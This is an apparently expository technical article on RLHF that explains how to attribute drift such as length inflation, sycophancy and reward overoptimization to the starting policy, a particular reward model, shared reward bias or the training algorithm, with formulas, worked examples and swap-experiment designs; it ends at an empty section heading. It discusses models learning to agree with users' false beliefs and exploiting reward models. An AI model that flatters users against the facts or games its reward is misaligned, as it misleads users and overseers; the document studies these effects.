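# Telling a Policy's Own Tendencies from the Quirks of One Reward Model in RLHF

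## How RLHF trains a policy, and where an unwanted behavior can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. People compare answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

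RLHF also changes things that nobody set out to change. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model's average answer on the WebGPT question-answering dataset grew from 100 tokens to 230 (a token is a word or a piece of one). People may prefer long answers, in which case any scoring model trained on their judgments would reward length. This particular scoring model may instead have come to favor long answers by accident, in which case a second copy trained from scratch would not. Or the training algorithm may lengthen answers whatever the scores are. One training run with one scoring model looks the same in all three cases, and inspecting the finished model more closely won't distinguish them. That requires changing one part of the pipeline and running it again. According to the paper, earlier work had noticed the growth in length but largely dismissed it as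 an artifact of the algorithm, while the paper's own experiments pointed mainly to the scoring models.

### The pipeline

In reinforcement learning, the policy is what chooses actions. In RLHF, it is the language model being trained. It begins as a pretrained model that only continues text. Engineers fine-tune it on example answers (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT) until it answers questions, and the result is the starting policy.

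The starting policy then generates several responses to each prompt, and raters say which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The preference data is a collection of such pairs, each labeled with the preferred response.

The next step is to train a reward model on the preference data. The reward model is also usually a language model, but its last layer outputs a single number, which scores a given response to a given prompt. It learns to give preferred responses higher scores. In the last step, policy optimization, an algorithm adjusts the policy so that its responses score well.

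Developers usually repeat these steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes production systems in which teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models. A policy trained in one round may therefore write the responses that raters compare in the next, so a habit from the first round can enter the second round's data.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y1 to y2 is then

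P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a long answer scores 2.0 and a short one 1.0. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater picks the long answer is σ(1), or about 0.73. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the rater's choice. It is 0.31 if the rater picks the long answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the short one, in which case training pushes the two scores together. Over tens of thousands of pairs, the scores come to reflect whatever features correlate with being picked.

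A label records which answer the rater chose, but not why. If one rater chooses the longer answer because it is more accurate and another chooses it because it looks thorough, their labels are identical.

The formula also uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 7 and 6 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change how well the reward model fits the data. The raw scores of two reward models therefore have no common zero, and comparing them directly can be meaningless. The researchers dealt with this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

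### What the policy maximizes

If the policy simply chased the highest score, it could wander off into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The usual objective therefore has a second term:

maximize: expected r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the starting policy's, as the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. (Notation varies. Some papers write λ for β, and in others a *larger* β means stronger optimization.)

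Lambert derives the exact solution to this objective. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting policy, multiplied by e^(r/β). The smaller β is, the more a given difference in reward changes the policy's behavior. For example, a starting policy might give a long answer 20% of the time and a short one 80% of the time, while the reward model scores the long one 1 point higher. The optimal policy then gives the long answer about 40% of the time with β = 1, about 65% with β = 0.5, and almost always with β = 0.1.

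If the reward model gave every response the same score, the best policy would be the starting policy, unchanged. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conclude that optimization can amplify a bias but doesn't create one, so the bias must come from the learned reward. This seems right for the exact solution, but real training only approximates that solution, and the algorithm could introduce a bias of its own in doing so.

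### Four ways to use the preferences

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, works in rounds. In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. Another model, the value function, predicts the score at each token. The advantage is the result minus this prediction, and PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. Clipping stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction in the desired direction. Ouyang and colleagues initialized the value function from the reward model. In a setup like theirs, anyone who swaps the reward model also changes the value function's starting point, unless they deliberately keep it the same.

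Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, does not use a value function. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the advantage of each is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The standard version then averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so each token in a longer response has less weight. In a small example of Lambert's, each token of a four-token response receives a gradient of 0.25, while each token of a seven-token response receives 0.14. Per token, training therefore discourages bad responses less when they are long, and also encourages good responses less when they are long. Which effect is larger will depend on the run, but both can occur without a reward model that favors length.

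Best-of-n samples n responses from a fixed policy, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is a fairly gentle form of optimization, since the KL divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. Because the policy's weights never change, best-of-n is useful for finding the cause of a behavior. If the selected responses are longer than the average sample, the reward model's ranking caused the difference.

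Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution above so that β times the log-ratio between the policy and the starting policy serves as the score in the Bradley-Terry formula. There is therefore no reward model to swap, and a bias in the pairs reaches the policy directly. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of *both* responses in a pair, the rejected one more than the preferred one. Some researchers suspect that the freed probability goes to kinds of response that appear nowhere in the data.

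### Where the behavior could come from

Now go back to the answers that doubled in length, and follow the pipeline down.

An unwanted behavior can first enter through the raters, who may favor long answers or be biased by their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when collecting training labels, but asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Labels can also come from upvotes on a technical forum, as in one of the datasets Singhal and colleagues used, or from a language model acting as judge, as in many current datasets. Lambert reports that GPT-4, a common judge, has a known length bias and favors text like its own. Any bias in the labels will tend to reach every reward model trained on them. Swapping one such reward model for another would leave the resulting behavior in place, so a reader might wrongly attribute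 it to the policy.

The choice of response pairs can introduce a bias even when every label is correct, since the labels only compare the responses in each pair. In an extreme case described by Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took the preferred responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. The larger model presumably writes better answers, but any other consistent difference between the two models' answers, such as length, tone or layout, also predicts the label.

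An unwanted behavior can also come from two features of the reward model that have little to do with human preferences. One is its base model, the pretrained model it was trained from. The other is the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models differing only in their seeds were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons but could score a trained policy's responses quite differently. Swapping one reward model for another is a good way to expose quirks of this kind. The researchers also found errors that all their reward models shared, which a swap among those models would miss.

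The starting policy matters because optimization reweights behaviors the policy already has. If its correct answers happen to be its long ones, training against a reward model that scores only correctness will lengthen the average answer, even though nothing in the system rewards length itself. The starting policy and the reward model are also often related. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from the fine-tuned language model and used reward-model scores to choose which fine-tuned model to start from, so each had influenced the other before reinforcement learning began.

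Earlier work on response length identified the training algorithm as the likely cause. GRPO's averaging is one way it can affect length, and the cap on response length that most training runs impose is another. Lambert recommends penalizing responses that hit the cap before finishing, which favors shorter answers regardless of how the reward model would have scored them. He also holds that, among DPO variants, the choice of algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data. That is plausible for overall performance, but it's less clear that it holds for side effects.

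The last component is the judge that measures the result. Deciding whether the longer answers are better usually requires a judge, though counting their tokens does not. Singhal and colleagues relied partly on simulated preferences, in which language models stand in for human raters, and warned that these may favor length. If they do, a policy that has only become wordier will appear to have improved.

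### Three behaviors to follow

Length inflation is the growth of responses during RLHF beyond what the task calls for. Some growth may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be more informative, but it is hard to tell how much.

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user says or implies even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgment, for instance by confirming a mistaken calculation. Shapira and colleagues measure it as the average degree of agreement on prompts that convey a false belief, excluding errors the model would make without any hint from the user. They note that existing evidence often does not show whether the learned reward, the algorithm or some interaction of the two makes sycophancy increase.

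Overoptimization occurs when scores from the reward model used in training keep rising while true quality stalls or falls. Detecting it requires comparing those scores with a second measure of quality, so a single response or the scores alone can't reveal it. The second measure is often another reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger one, trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones used in training. Since its errors might match theirs, they also collected judgments from a separate language model that had not been trained on those data.

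## What counts as a policy tendency and what counts as a reward-model artifact

The drift in one of these behaviors, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, is the change in how often it appears between the start and end of RLHF. A part of the pipeline caused the drift if changing that part would have prevented it. The cleanest way to define each possible cause is therefore by what someone would have to replace to make the drift go away.

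### Three causes, defined by replacement

A **reward-model artifact** is drift that appears under one reward model but not under others built for the same purpose. To test for one, researchers can train a new reward model on the same preference data, with a different seed or base model, and then use it to train the same starting policy with the same algorithm. If the drift disappears, it was an artifact of the first reward model.

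A **shared reward bias** is a preference that independently trained reward models have in common. Training a new reward model on the same data doesn't remove the policy drift this bias causes. New data usually does, such as labels from raters who don't favor agreement. But new labels may not overcome a bias that all the reward models inherited from related base models.

A **policy-side cause** is a property of the starting policy or the training algorithm that produces drift toward a behavior even if the reward doesn't favor it. The drift would persist with a new reward model or new preference data. Removing it requires changing the starting policy or how training runs.

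Reward models trained on the same labels can share a bias. Swapping one of these models for another doesn't remove the bias, so if the only choices are "the policy" and "the reward model," the bias tends to be wrongly attributed to the policy.

Whether a bias counts as an artifact or as shared also depends on which reward models are compared. If five reward models all descend from a base model with an unusual bias toward bullet points, swapping among the five makes the bias look universal. A sixth from another model family might show that the bias is specific to that base model. A claim that a bias is shared should therefore list the reward models that share it.

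All three definitions involve replacing one part and comparing the results. The comparison is complicated because the reward and the starting policy don't contribute separate, fixed amounts of drift, even in the ideal case.

### A formula for drift

For a given prompt x, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective is, in symbols,

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

π₀ is the starting policy, and the normalizer Z(x) is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's responses to x. Control theorists were using this form in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

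There is a short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). Substituting the formula for π\* into the objective shows that any policy π achieves

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy. For any other policy, the objective is lower by exactly β times that policy's KL divergence from π\*.

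Now let g(x, y) measure a behavior, for instance 1 if the response agrees with a false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief. Write E₀ for an average over the starting policy's responses. The average of g under the optimal policy is E₀[g · e^(r/β)] / Z. Subtracting the starting average, E₀[g], gives the drift:

drift = (E₀[g · e^(r/β)] − E₀[g] · E₀[e^(r/β)]) / Z = Cov₀(g, e^(r/β)) / Z.

This is the central result of Shapira and colleagues. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so strong optimization means a large β in their paper and a small one here.) When responses that show the behavior tend to have above-average values of e^(r/β), the covariance is positive and the behavior becomes more common.

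The right-hand side depends only on the starting policy's responses and their scores, so anyone who has both can estimate the optimal policy without training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt.

For a yes-or-no behavior the formula becomes simpler. Let p be its starting rate, m₁ the average of e^(r/β) among responses that show it, and m₀ the average among those that don't. Then

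drift = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

or, equivalently, optimization multiplies the odds of the behavior by m₁/m₀. The factor p(1 − p) means that there is little drift when the starting policy almost always or almost never shows the behavior, unless the scores differ enormously.

When optimization is weak (β is large), e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the drift is approximately Cov₀(g, r)/β. The drift's direction then depends only on whether responses with the behavior score higher on average than those without it.

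### Two reward models and three starting policies

Suppose β = 1 and one reward model scores every agreeing answer 1 point above every correction. Optimization then multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.72. A second reward model scores agreement 0.5 points below correction, so optimization multiplies the odds by about 0.61. The table shows how often the optimal policy agrees.

| Starting agreement rate | Reward favors agreement by 1 | Reward disfavors agreement by 0.5 |
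|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 40.5% | 13.2% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 37.8% |

The first reward model raises the agreement rate by 1.7 percentage points in a policy that started at 1% and by 23.1 points in one that started at 50%. Replacing it with the second reward model changes the final rate by about 2 points in the policy that started at 1% and by about 35 points in the other. Two researchers who each studied only one of these policies could therefore reasonably reach opposite conclusions about whether the choice of reward model matters much.

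We can't uniquely divide the drift between the reward model and the policy, because the split depends on which we switch first. The run with the agreement-favoring reward model and the 50% policy drifts up by 23.1 points, while the run with the other reward model and the 20% policy drifts down by 6.8, a gap of 29.9 points. Starting from the second run, if we switch the reward model first, it accounts for +35.4 points of the gap and the policy for −5.4. If we switch the policy first, it accounts for +2.6 points and the reward model for +27.3. The policy's contribution changes sign depending on the order, and the runs provide no basis for choosing one order over the other.

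Measuring in log-odds does not always solve this problem. The agreement-favoring reward model adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of all three policies only because, in this example, all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another. In general, m₁ and m₀ are averages over the answers the starting policy writes, so two policies that agree equally often can still drift by different amounts.

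How fast a policy learns also depends on both the policy and the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that one reward model can be better for training some starting policies while a second is better for others, even when all the policies start with equal true quality. To learn quickly, a policy needs scores that vary among the responses it actually produces, and a reward model that separates one policy's responses may give nearly the same score to all of another's.

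### The best-of-n version

Under best-of-n, only the ranking of the responses matters. Let U(y) be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than y. If there are no ties, Shapira and colleagues show that

drift = n · Cov₀(g, U^(n−1)).

Unlike the formula for π\*, this describes the selection procedure exactly and doesn't rely on training reaching an optimum.

The example above has many ties because all agreeing answers have the same score. Applied to the 20% policy with n = 4, the formula gives a drift of 31 points and an agreement rate of 51%, which is too low. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) cites an exact expression that handles ties. If F is the share of responses scoring at or below some level, and F⁻ is the share scoring strictly below it, best-of-n returns a response at that level with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. For agreement, F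 is 1 and F⁻ is 0.8, so the probability is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, because best-of-4 returns a correction only if all four samples are corrections.

A gap of 0.01 would give the same 59% as a gap of 1. Best-of-n therefore shows the direction of a reward model's preference but, in a case like this, not its strength. It can also shift a policy only so far. In an example from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the KL divergence levels off at log 2, or about 0.69, however large n becomes. The divergence would level off for the 50% policy too, because more samples change nothing once every selected answer agrees.

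Best-of-n is still a good stand-in for training in one respect. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds that best-of-n's win rate against the starting policy is within one percentage point of the highest that any policy could achieve at the same KL divergence. This result covers only win rate, so a side effect such as agreement could still differ between best-of-n and training.

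### What a reward values and what it encourages

The phrase "without any preference for the behavior in the reward" in the definition of a policy-side cause needs careful reading, because the covariance is positive whenever a behavior and a high score go together in the starting policy's responses, even if the behavior did not contribute to the score.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, demonstrated this with sycophancy. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Except in runs without suggestions, each prompt also included an answer suggested by another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the finished models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When the suggestions were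 right only 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, wrong suggestions had almost no influence by the end of training.

All of these runs used the same reward rule and initial model, and the researchers changed only the training prompts. A different accurate reward for correctness wouldn't have helped, so this is a policy-side cause in the sense defined above, counting the prompts as part of the training process. But the reward also contributed, since without it training wouldn't have pushed the models to follow suggestions more often.

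A researcher can measure how much a reward model itself rewards a feature by deleting the feature from a response, keeping everything else, and seeing how far the score falls. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, call the average fall the feature's counterfactual price. They altered reward models' prices for headers, lists and other features, then forecast how six policies would change under further training. Forecasts based on the prices explained 50% of the change after 200 steps, while forecasts based on the features' covariance with the change in reward explained 82%. Almost all of the difference came from changes in length, of which the price-based forecasts explained 7% and the covariance-based forecasts 84%. This was apparently because reward models that rewarded headers more also gave long responses higher scores.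 The prices don't capture this effect because length was not one of the features the researchers could delete.

How much a feature changes the score depends on both the reward model and the rest of the response, which the policy writes. When Wang and colleagues deleted headers and bold text from 18,537 responses, the average score fell by 0.17 standard deviations. Deleting only list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49.

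Explaining any drift requires knowing whether the reward model would reward the behavior by itself and whether the behavior occurs alongside something else that it rewards. A covariance combines these two effects, and separating them requires editing the responses or changing the prompts.

### Cases that strain the definitions

For **a behavior that never appears in the starting policy's samples**, the formula gives no drift under any reward if p is exactly zero. Soubki and colleagues make the same point about their simulations, which use a small table of possible responses. If no response in the table shows a trait, the trait can't rise or fall. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable automatic graders, notes that a policy too weak to produce an exploit can't learn to use it.

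Language models, however, give almost any text some probability, so a behavior that seems absent is usually just too rare to have been observed. Suppose a behavior has a starting probability of one in a million, responses that show it earn 1 more reward than those that don't, and β = 0.1. The odds of the behavior grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so the optimal policy shows it about 2% of the time. An actual run might never reach that rate, because the behavior might never be sampled. Each 200-step run by Wang and colleagues generated 102,400 responses, and a one-in-a-million behavior would most likely not occur in any of them.

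If two starting policies train against the same reward model and only one develops the behavior, the definitions don't count the behavior as that policy's own tendency, because the reward favored it and the starting policy made it possible. Replacing either one would have prevented the drift.

Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a rare response with an extreme score makes stronger optimization reverse the direction of drift. As an illustration, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. Agreeing answers then average 1 and corrections average 0.05. Starting from a 50% agreement rate, the optimal policy agrees 59.7% of the time with β = 2, 52.4% with β = 1, and 3.2% with β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, each high-scoring correction gets about 22,000 times the weight of an ordinary one.

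Suppose a second reward model is identical except that it gives those rare corrections a 0. With this model, the policy agrees 62.2% of the time at β = 2 and 88.1% at β = 0.5. Swapping the reward models changes the agreement rate by less than 3 points at β = 2, but by 85 points at β = 0.5. A researcher who tested only the weaker setting, β = 2, might conclude that the two models share a bias toward agreement. They give different scores to only one in 200 of the starting policy's responses, so a test on held-out comparisons could easily miss the difference.

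A reward model may favor agreeing answers because raters really do prefer them. In the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 1 corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer 73% of the time. If they do choose it that often, a reward model with this gap has learned correctly, and every other competent reward model trained on their labels will have roughly the same gap. The definitions still class this as a shared reward bias, though "bias" may be an unfair word for it. Swapping reward models can't show whether a preference is unwanted, which is a separate question from where it came from.

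Optimization can still exaggerate a preference that the reward model has learned accurately. A policy that starts at 50% agreement and trains with β = 1 ends at 73.1%, the rate at which raters chose agreement. With the same reward model and β = 0.1, it agrees more than 99.9% of the time.

How the policy drifts depends on how strongly raters feel, as well as how many comparisons agreement wins. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers beat a correction 73% of the time, but the other 20% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then pick agreement in 59% of all comparisons. But if corrections score 0, the bad answers score about −4.6, which brings the average for agreement below 0, so weak optimization would make the policy slightly *less* agreeable. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when agreement wins nearly every comparison.

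**Training may stop short of the optimum.** The formula describes where training would end if it could search all possible policies for unlimited time. Wang and colleagues found that their training stopped well short of that point. Under weak optimization, the drift should equal the covariance multiplied by 1/β. In their main runs 1/β was 200, but the multipliers that fit the data after 200 steps were between 41 and 49. In longer runs at several values of β, formatting at first increased at about the same speed regardless of β, then leveled off too low. Cutting β to a quarter should have quadrupled the final change, but it less than doubled it. They suspect that training has some built-in resistance to change in addition to the KL penalty. They tested only one policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, so the size of the shortfall may not carry over to other setups.

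A more general identity applies to real training runs. Let ω be a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Soubki and colleagues show that the change in any behavior g that can be measured from the text is exactly Cov(ω, g), where the covariance is under the policy before the update. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread under selection. At the ideal optimum, ω is e^(r/β)/Z, and the identity becomes the formula above. In a real run, ω also includes whatever the algorithm adds. Since ω is known only after the update, the identity can be used to explain drift but not to predict it.

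Training with random rewards is the clearest way to see what an algorithm adds. A random reward is, on average, uncorrelated with any behavior, so the optimal policy is the starting policy. Yet *Checking the Checkers* recounts that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards that tracked correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly vanished on newer problems.

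Researchers still disagree about what causes the gains. One explanation is that the clipping step in GRPO favors responses that were already likely under the model, which for this model include reasoning written as code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Others attribute the gains to the model's general strength. The clipping explanation looks incomplete, since *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that some runs without clipping also did well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also reports benefits in other model families, where clipping mainly affected how varied the policy's responses were.

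That effect on variety is better established than the gains in accuracy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that with random rewards, the ordinary part of the update averages to zero, leaving only the effect of clipping. In pretrained models, clipping pushes the variety of responses in a consistent direction. When the experiment was repeated on a model with random initial weights, clipping almost never occurred at the usual setting, and the consistent push was absent even with a clipping range ten times tighter. The cause is on the policy side, since the random reward favored no response, but the effect requires both the clipping rule and a pretrained starting policy.

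## How to design a reward-model swap, and what each outcome shows

Suppose a policy's answers grow by 60 tokens when it trains with reward model A. A researcher trains the same starting policy again with reward model B, and the answers grow by 60 tokens again. It is tempting to conclude that this policy becomes wordy whatever the reward. That conclusion follows only if four premises hold:

1. Only the reward model differed between the two runs.
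2. The two reward models do not share a bias toward length.
3. Both runs applied comparable optimization pressure.
4. The measure of the behavior is independent of both reward models.

### Where the argument can fail

Two runs can easily differ in more than the reward model. The value function in PPO may start from the reward model's weights, as it did for InstructGPT. A developer may tune the learning rate separately for each run, or keep whichever checkpoint earned the highest driving reward, which could come early in one run and late in the other. Any of these could change the length of the answers, and a reader would then attribute the difference to the reward model. To avoid this, both runs need the same starting policy, list of prompts, training settings and initial value function, as well as a stopping rule that ignores the driving reward.

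If the reward models share a bias toward length, much as those of Eisenstein and colleagues shared some errors, we would wrongly attribute the growth in length to the policy. This is a risk only when the growth survives the swap, because if it vanishes under B, the two reward models evidently did not have the same effect on length.

If answers grow longer when training with reward model A but not with B, A may still not be the cause. Suppose the training algorithm adds about 20 tokens under any reward, A's scores don't depend on length, and B scores short answers just high enough to cancel the growth. The swap would then give the same result, even though B is the one that scores answers by length. Comparing two reward models can show that the choice between them matters, but finding out which is unusual takes more reward models or a run with a reward that favors no answer over another.

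A swap can mislead when optimization pressure is unequal or weak. If the run with B barely moved the policy, B will look harmless. If both runs applied little optimization pressure, two quite different reward models can look alike, as they did at β = 2 in the earlier example with the rare, high-scoring corrections.

Length is easy to measure independently of the reward models, because anyone can count tokens. Quality is harder, because a judge related to reward model B will tend to overrate the policy trained with B, and a judge biased toward length will score longer answers as better. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier attempt at an independent measure by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split their preference data in two and trained a reward model on each part. They used one for RLHF and the other to evaluate the policy. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy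 moved away from its starting point. Both reward models started from base models pretrained on the same data, so they may have shared errors that made the gap smaller than a fully independent measure would have shown.

### Three kinds of swap, from cheapest to most expensive

The easiest swap is rescoring, which requires no training. The researcher uses reward model B to score answers from the policy trained with A. Eisenstein and colleagues did this during RLHF on a summarization task. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt and checked how closely pairs of reward models agreed on the ranking.

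B will usually score the answers A selected lower than A does, even if neither reward model has a bias. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and a random error, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of A and B are unrelated. If A is used to pick the best of 16 answers, the winner scores on average about 2.5 points above the mean on A's scale, but half of that is A's error, so B scores the same answer only about 1.25 points above the mean. A drop in score therefore shows that A overrated the answers it selected, which would happen with any imperfect scorer. The drop is weak evidence about length unless B's scores fall more for the long answers than for the short ones.

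Rescoring is more informative when both reward models score the *starting* policy's answers and we compare how strongly each score is associated with length. The covariance formula turns this into a forecast of drift, but the forecast depends on the answers in the sample, and training produces new ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies attempts to remove a bias from a reward model. It proves that scores on a fixed evaluation set cannot always distinguish a successful removal from one that moved the problem to another behavior or lowered true quality. It recommends testing the changed reward model on at least two starting policies, with best-of-n or actual training, and reporting the drift in length, confidence and sycophancy.

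Best-of-n takes somewhat more compute than rescoring because it requires generating many answers to each prompt, but a researcher can reuse those answers for every reward model. With 64 answers per prompt, for example, the researcher can select the answer that each of A, B and C scores highest, then compare the lengths of the three sets of selections. The starting policy, prompts and samples are identical across the three, and there is no training randomness. The optimization pressure is also about equal, because the KL divergence depends on n and hardly at all on the reward model, as long as there are few ties.

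Best-of-n is limited because it can't move far from the policy it samples from. At n = 64, the largest value Eisenstein and colleagues used, the KL divergence from that policy is at most about 3.2. A behavior that appears in one answer in 10,000 will almost never be among the 64 samples. Best-of-n also can't show the effects of the training algorithm, since it involves no training.

Full retraining covers both gaps. The researcher restarts training from the same starting policy with each reward model, using several random seeds for each. Each run in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours, with policies of at most 8 billion parameters. At that rate, three reward models with three seeds each would take 1,728 GPU-hours, and repeating everything at three values of β would bring the total to 5,184.

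Best-of-n is still a useful comparison after retraining. If training with A lengthens answers but best-of-n with A at a similar KL does not, A's ranking of the starting policy's answers can't fully explain the change. Either the training algorithm contributed, or the policy found new kinds of answers during training.

### What to replace in the reward model

"Another reward model" can mean several things, and what the two models still have in common limits what a surviving behavior can show.

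The smallest change is to retrain the reward model from the same base model on the same preference data, with a new random seed. This can remove only quirks that arose by chance in the original training run. A larger change is to use a base model pretrained with a different seed. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Few research groups can afford to do this with a modern base model, so most would have to use a different published model. That changes the architecture and pretraining data as well as the seed, but the two models may still have much in common because developers draw on much of the same web text.

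The mildest change to the data is to train the new reward model on a different part of the same dataset. This removes the influence of particular examples, but the raters, their instructions and the models that wrote the responses stay the same. Splitting the data also leaves each reward model with less of it, which may make both worse. A dataset from another source can replace the raters, instructions and response-writing models too, but the two datasets may still share a judge, for instance if the same language model labeled both.

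Hiring new raters to relabel the same pairs is the most precise test of the labels, because the prompts and responses stay fixed. If the old labels produce a reward model that makes the policy's answers longer and the new labels do not, the difference comes from either the labels or randomness in training. If answers still get longer with the new labels, the pairs may still be responsible, as they could be in datasets that pair a large model's answers with a small one's.

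It usually makes sense to start with the broadest swap the budget allows. If the behavior still grows with a new base model, new data and new raters, changing only the seed is unlikely to stop it. If the growth disappears, narrower swaps can locate the cause. Starting with a new seed costs less, but a behavior that survives it could still have almost any cause.

### Matching the optimization pressure

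Multiply all of a reward model's scores by a constant c. The ranking of every pair of answers stays the same, and so does the accuracy on held-out comparisons. But the training objective becomes

c · r − β · KL = c · (r − (β/c) · KL),

and the outer c doesn't affect which policy is best. As Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying the reward by c at a fixed β is therefore equivalent to dividing β by c. In the earlier example, the policy that starts at 20% agreement rises to about 40% with β = 1 and a reward gap of 1. With a second reward model that gives the same ranking but a gap of 3, it agrees 83% of the time. A researcher who used β = 1 for both might report that the second reward model is far more sycophantic, when the two differ only in scale.

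One solution is to rescale the scores. The relevant spread is the one among answers to the *same* prompt, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. If σ is the standard deviation of those scores, then under weak optimization the optimal policy's KL divergence is about

KL ≈ σ² / (2β²).

A reward model with four times the spread moves the policy about 16 times as far, measured by KL. Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation, σ, gives them the same spread.

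This also shows what a matched comparison measures. The weak-optimization drift from the previous section, Cov₀(g, r)/β, equals ρ · σ_g · σ/β, where ρ is the correlation between the behavior and the score and σ_g is the behavior's own standard deviation. Substituting the formula for KL gives

drift ≈ ρ · σ_g · √(2 · KL).

At equal KL, reward models produce different amounts of drift only because their scores correlate differently with the behavior. For example, if answer lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens and the KL is 0.08, a correlation of 0.5 produces a drift of 20 tokens, and a correlation of 0.1 produces a drift of 4.

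Rescaling may discard information about how strongly people felt, because a larger reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model means that raters were more consistent. A developer who plans to replace A with B and leave β unchanged needs the results without rescaling. Comparing how strongly the two reward models favor length requires rescaling.

These formulas also assume weak optimization and a policy that reaches the optimum. It is more reliable to train with each reward model at several values of β, measure the KL divergence of every finished policy, plot the behavior against KL, and compare the curves at the same KL. Eisenstein and colleagues trained separate policies in this way. KL and reward can instead be tracked during a single run, but a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its current KL.

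Comparing runs after the same number of steps is much less safe, because some reward models teach a given policy much faster than others.

GRPO is a partial exception to the rule about scale. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which cancels any constant factor c. Multiplying the reward therefore has no effect if the KL penalty is a separate term, as it is in many implementations. But the same division can inflate trivial preferences. If the answers in a group differ only in length and the reward model scores the long ones 0.01 higher, GRPO treats that gap as it would a gap of 1.

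Comparing policies at equal KL can be misleading when the behavior being studied is response length. A response's KL divergence is summed over its tokens, so a policy that writes longer answers has a higher total for the same change per token. Reporting KL per token as well would show whether this affects the comparison.

### A worked example with nine runs

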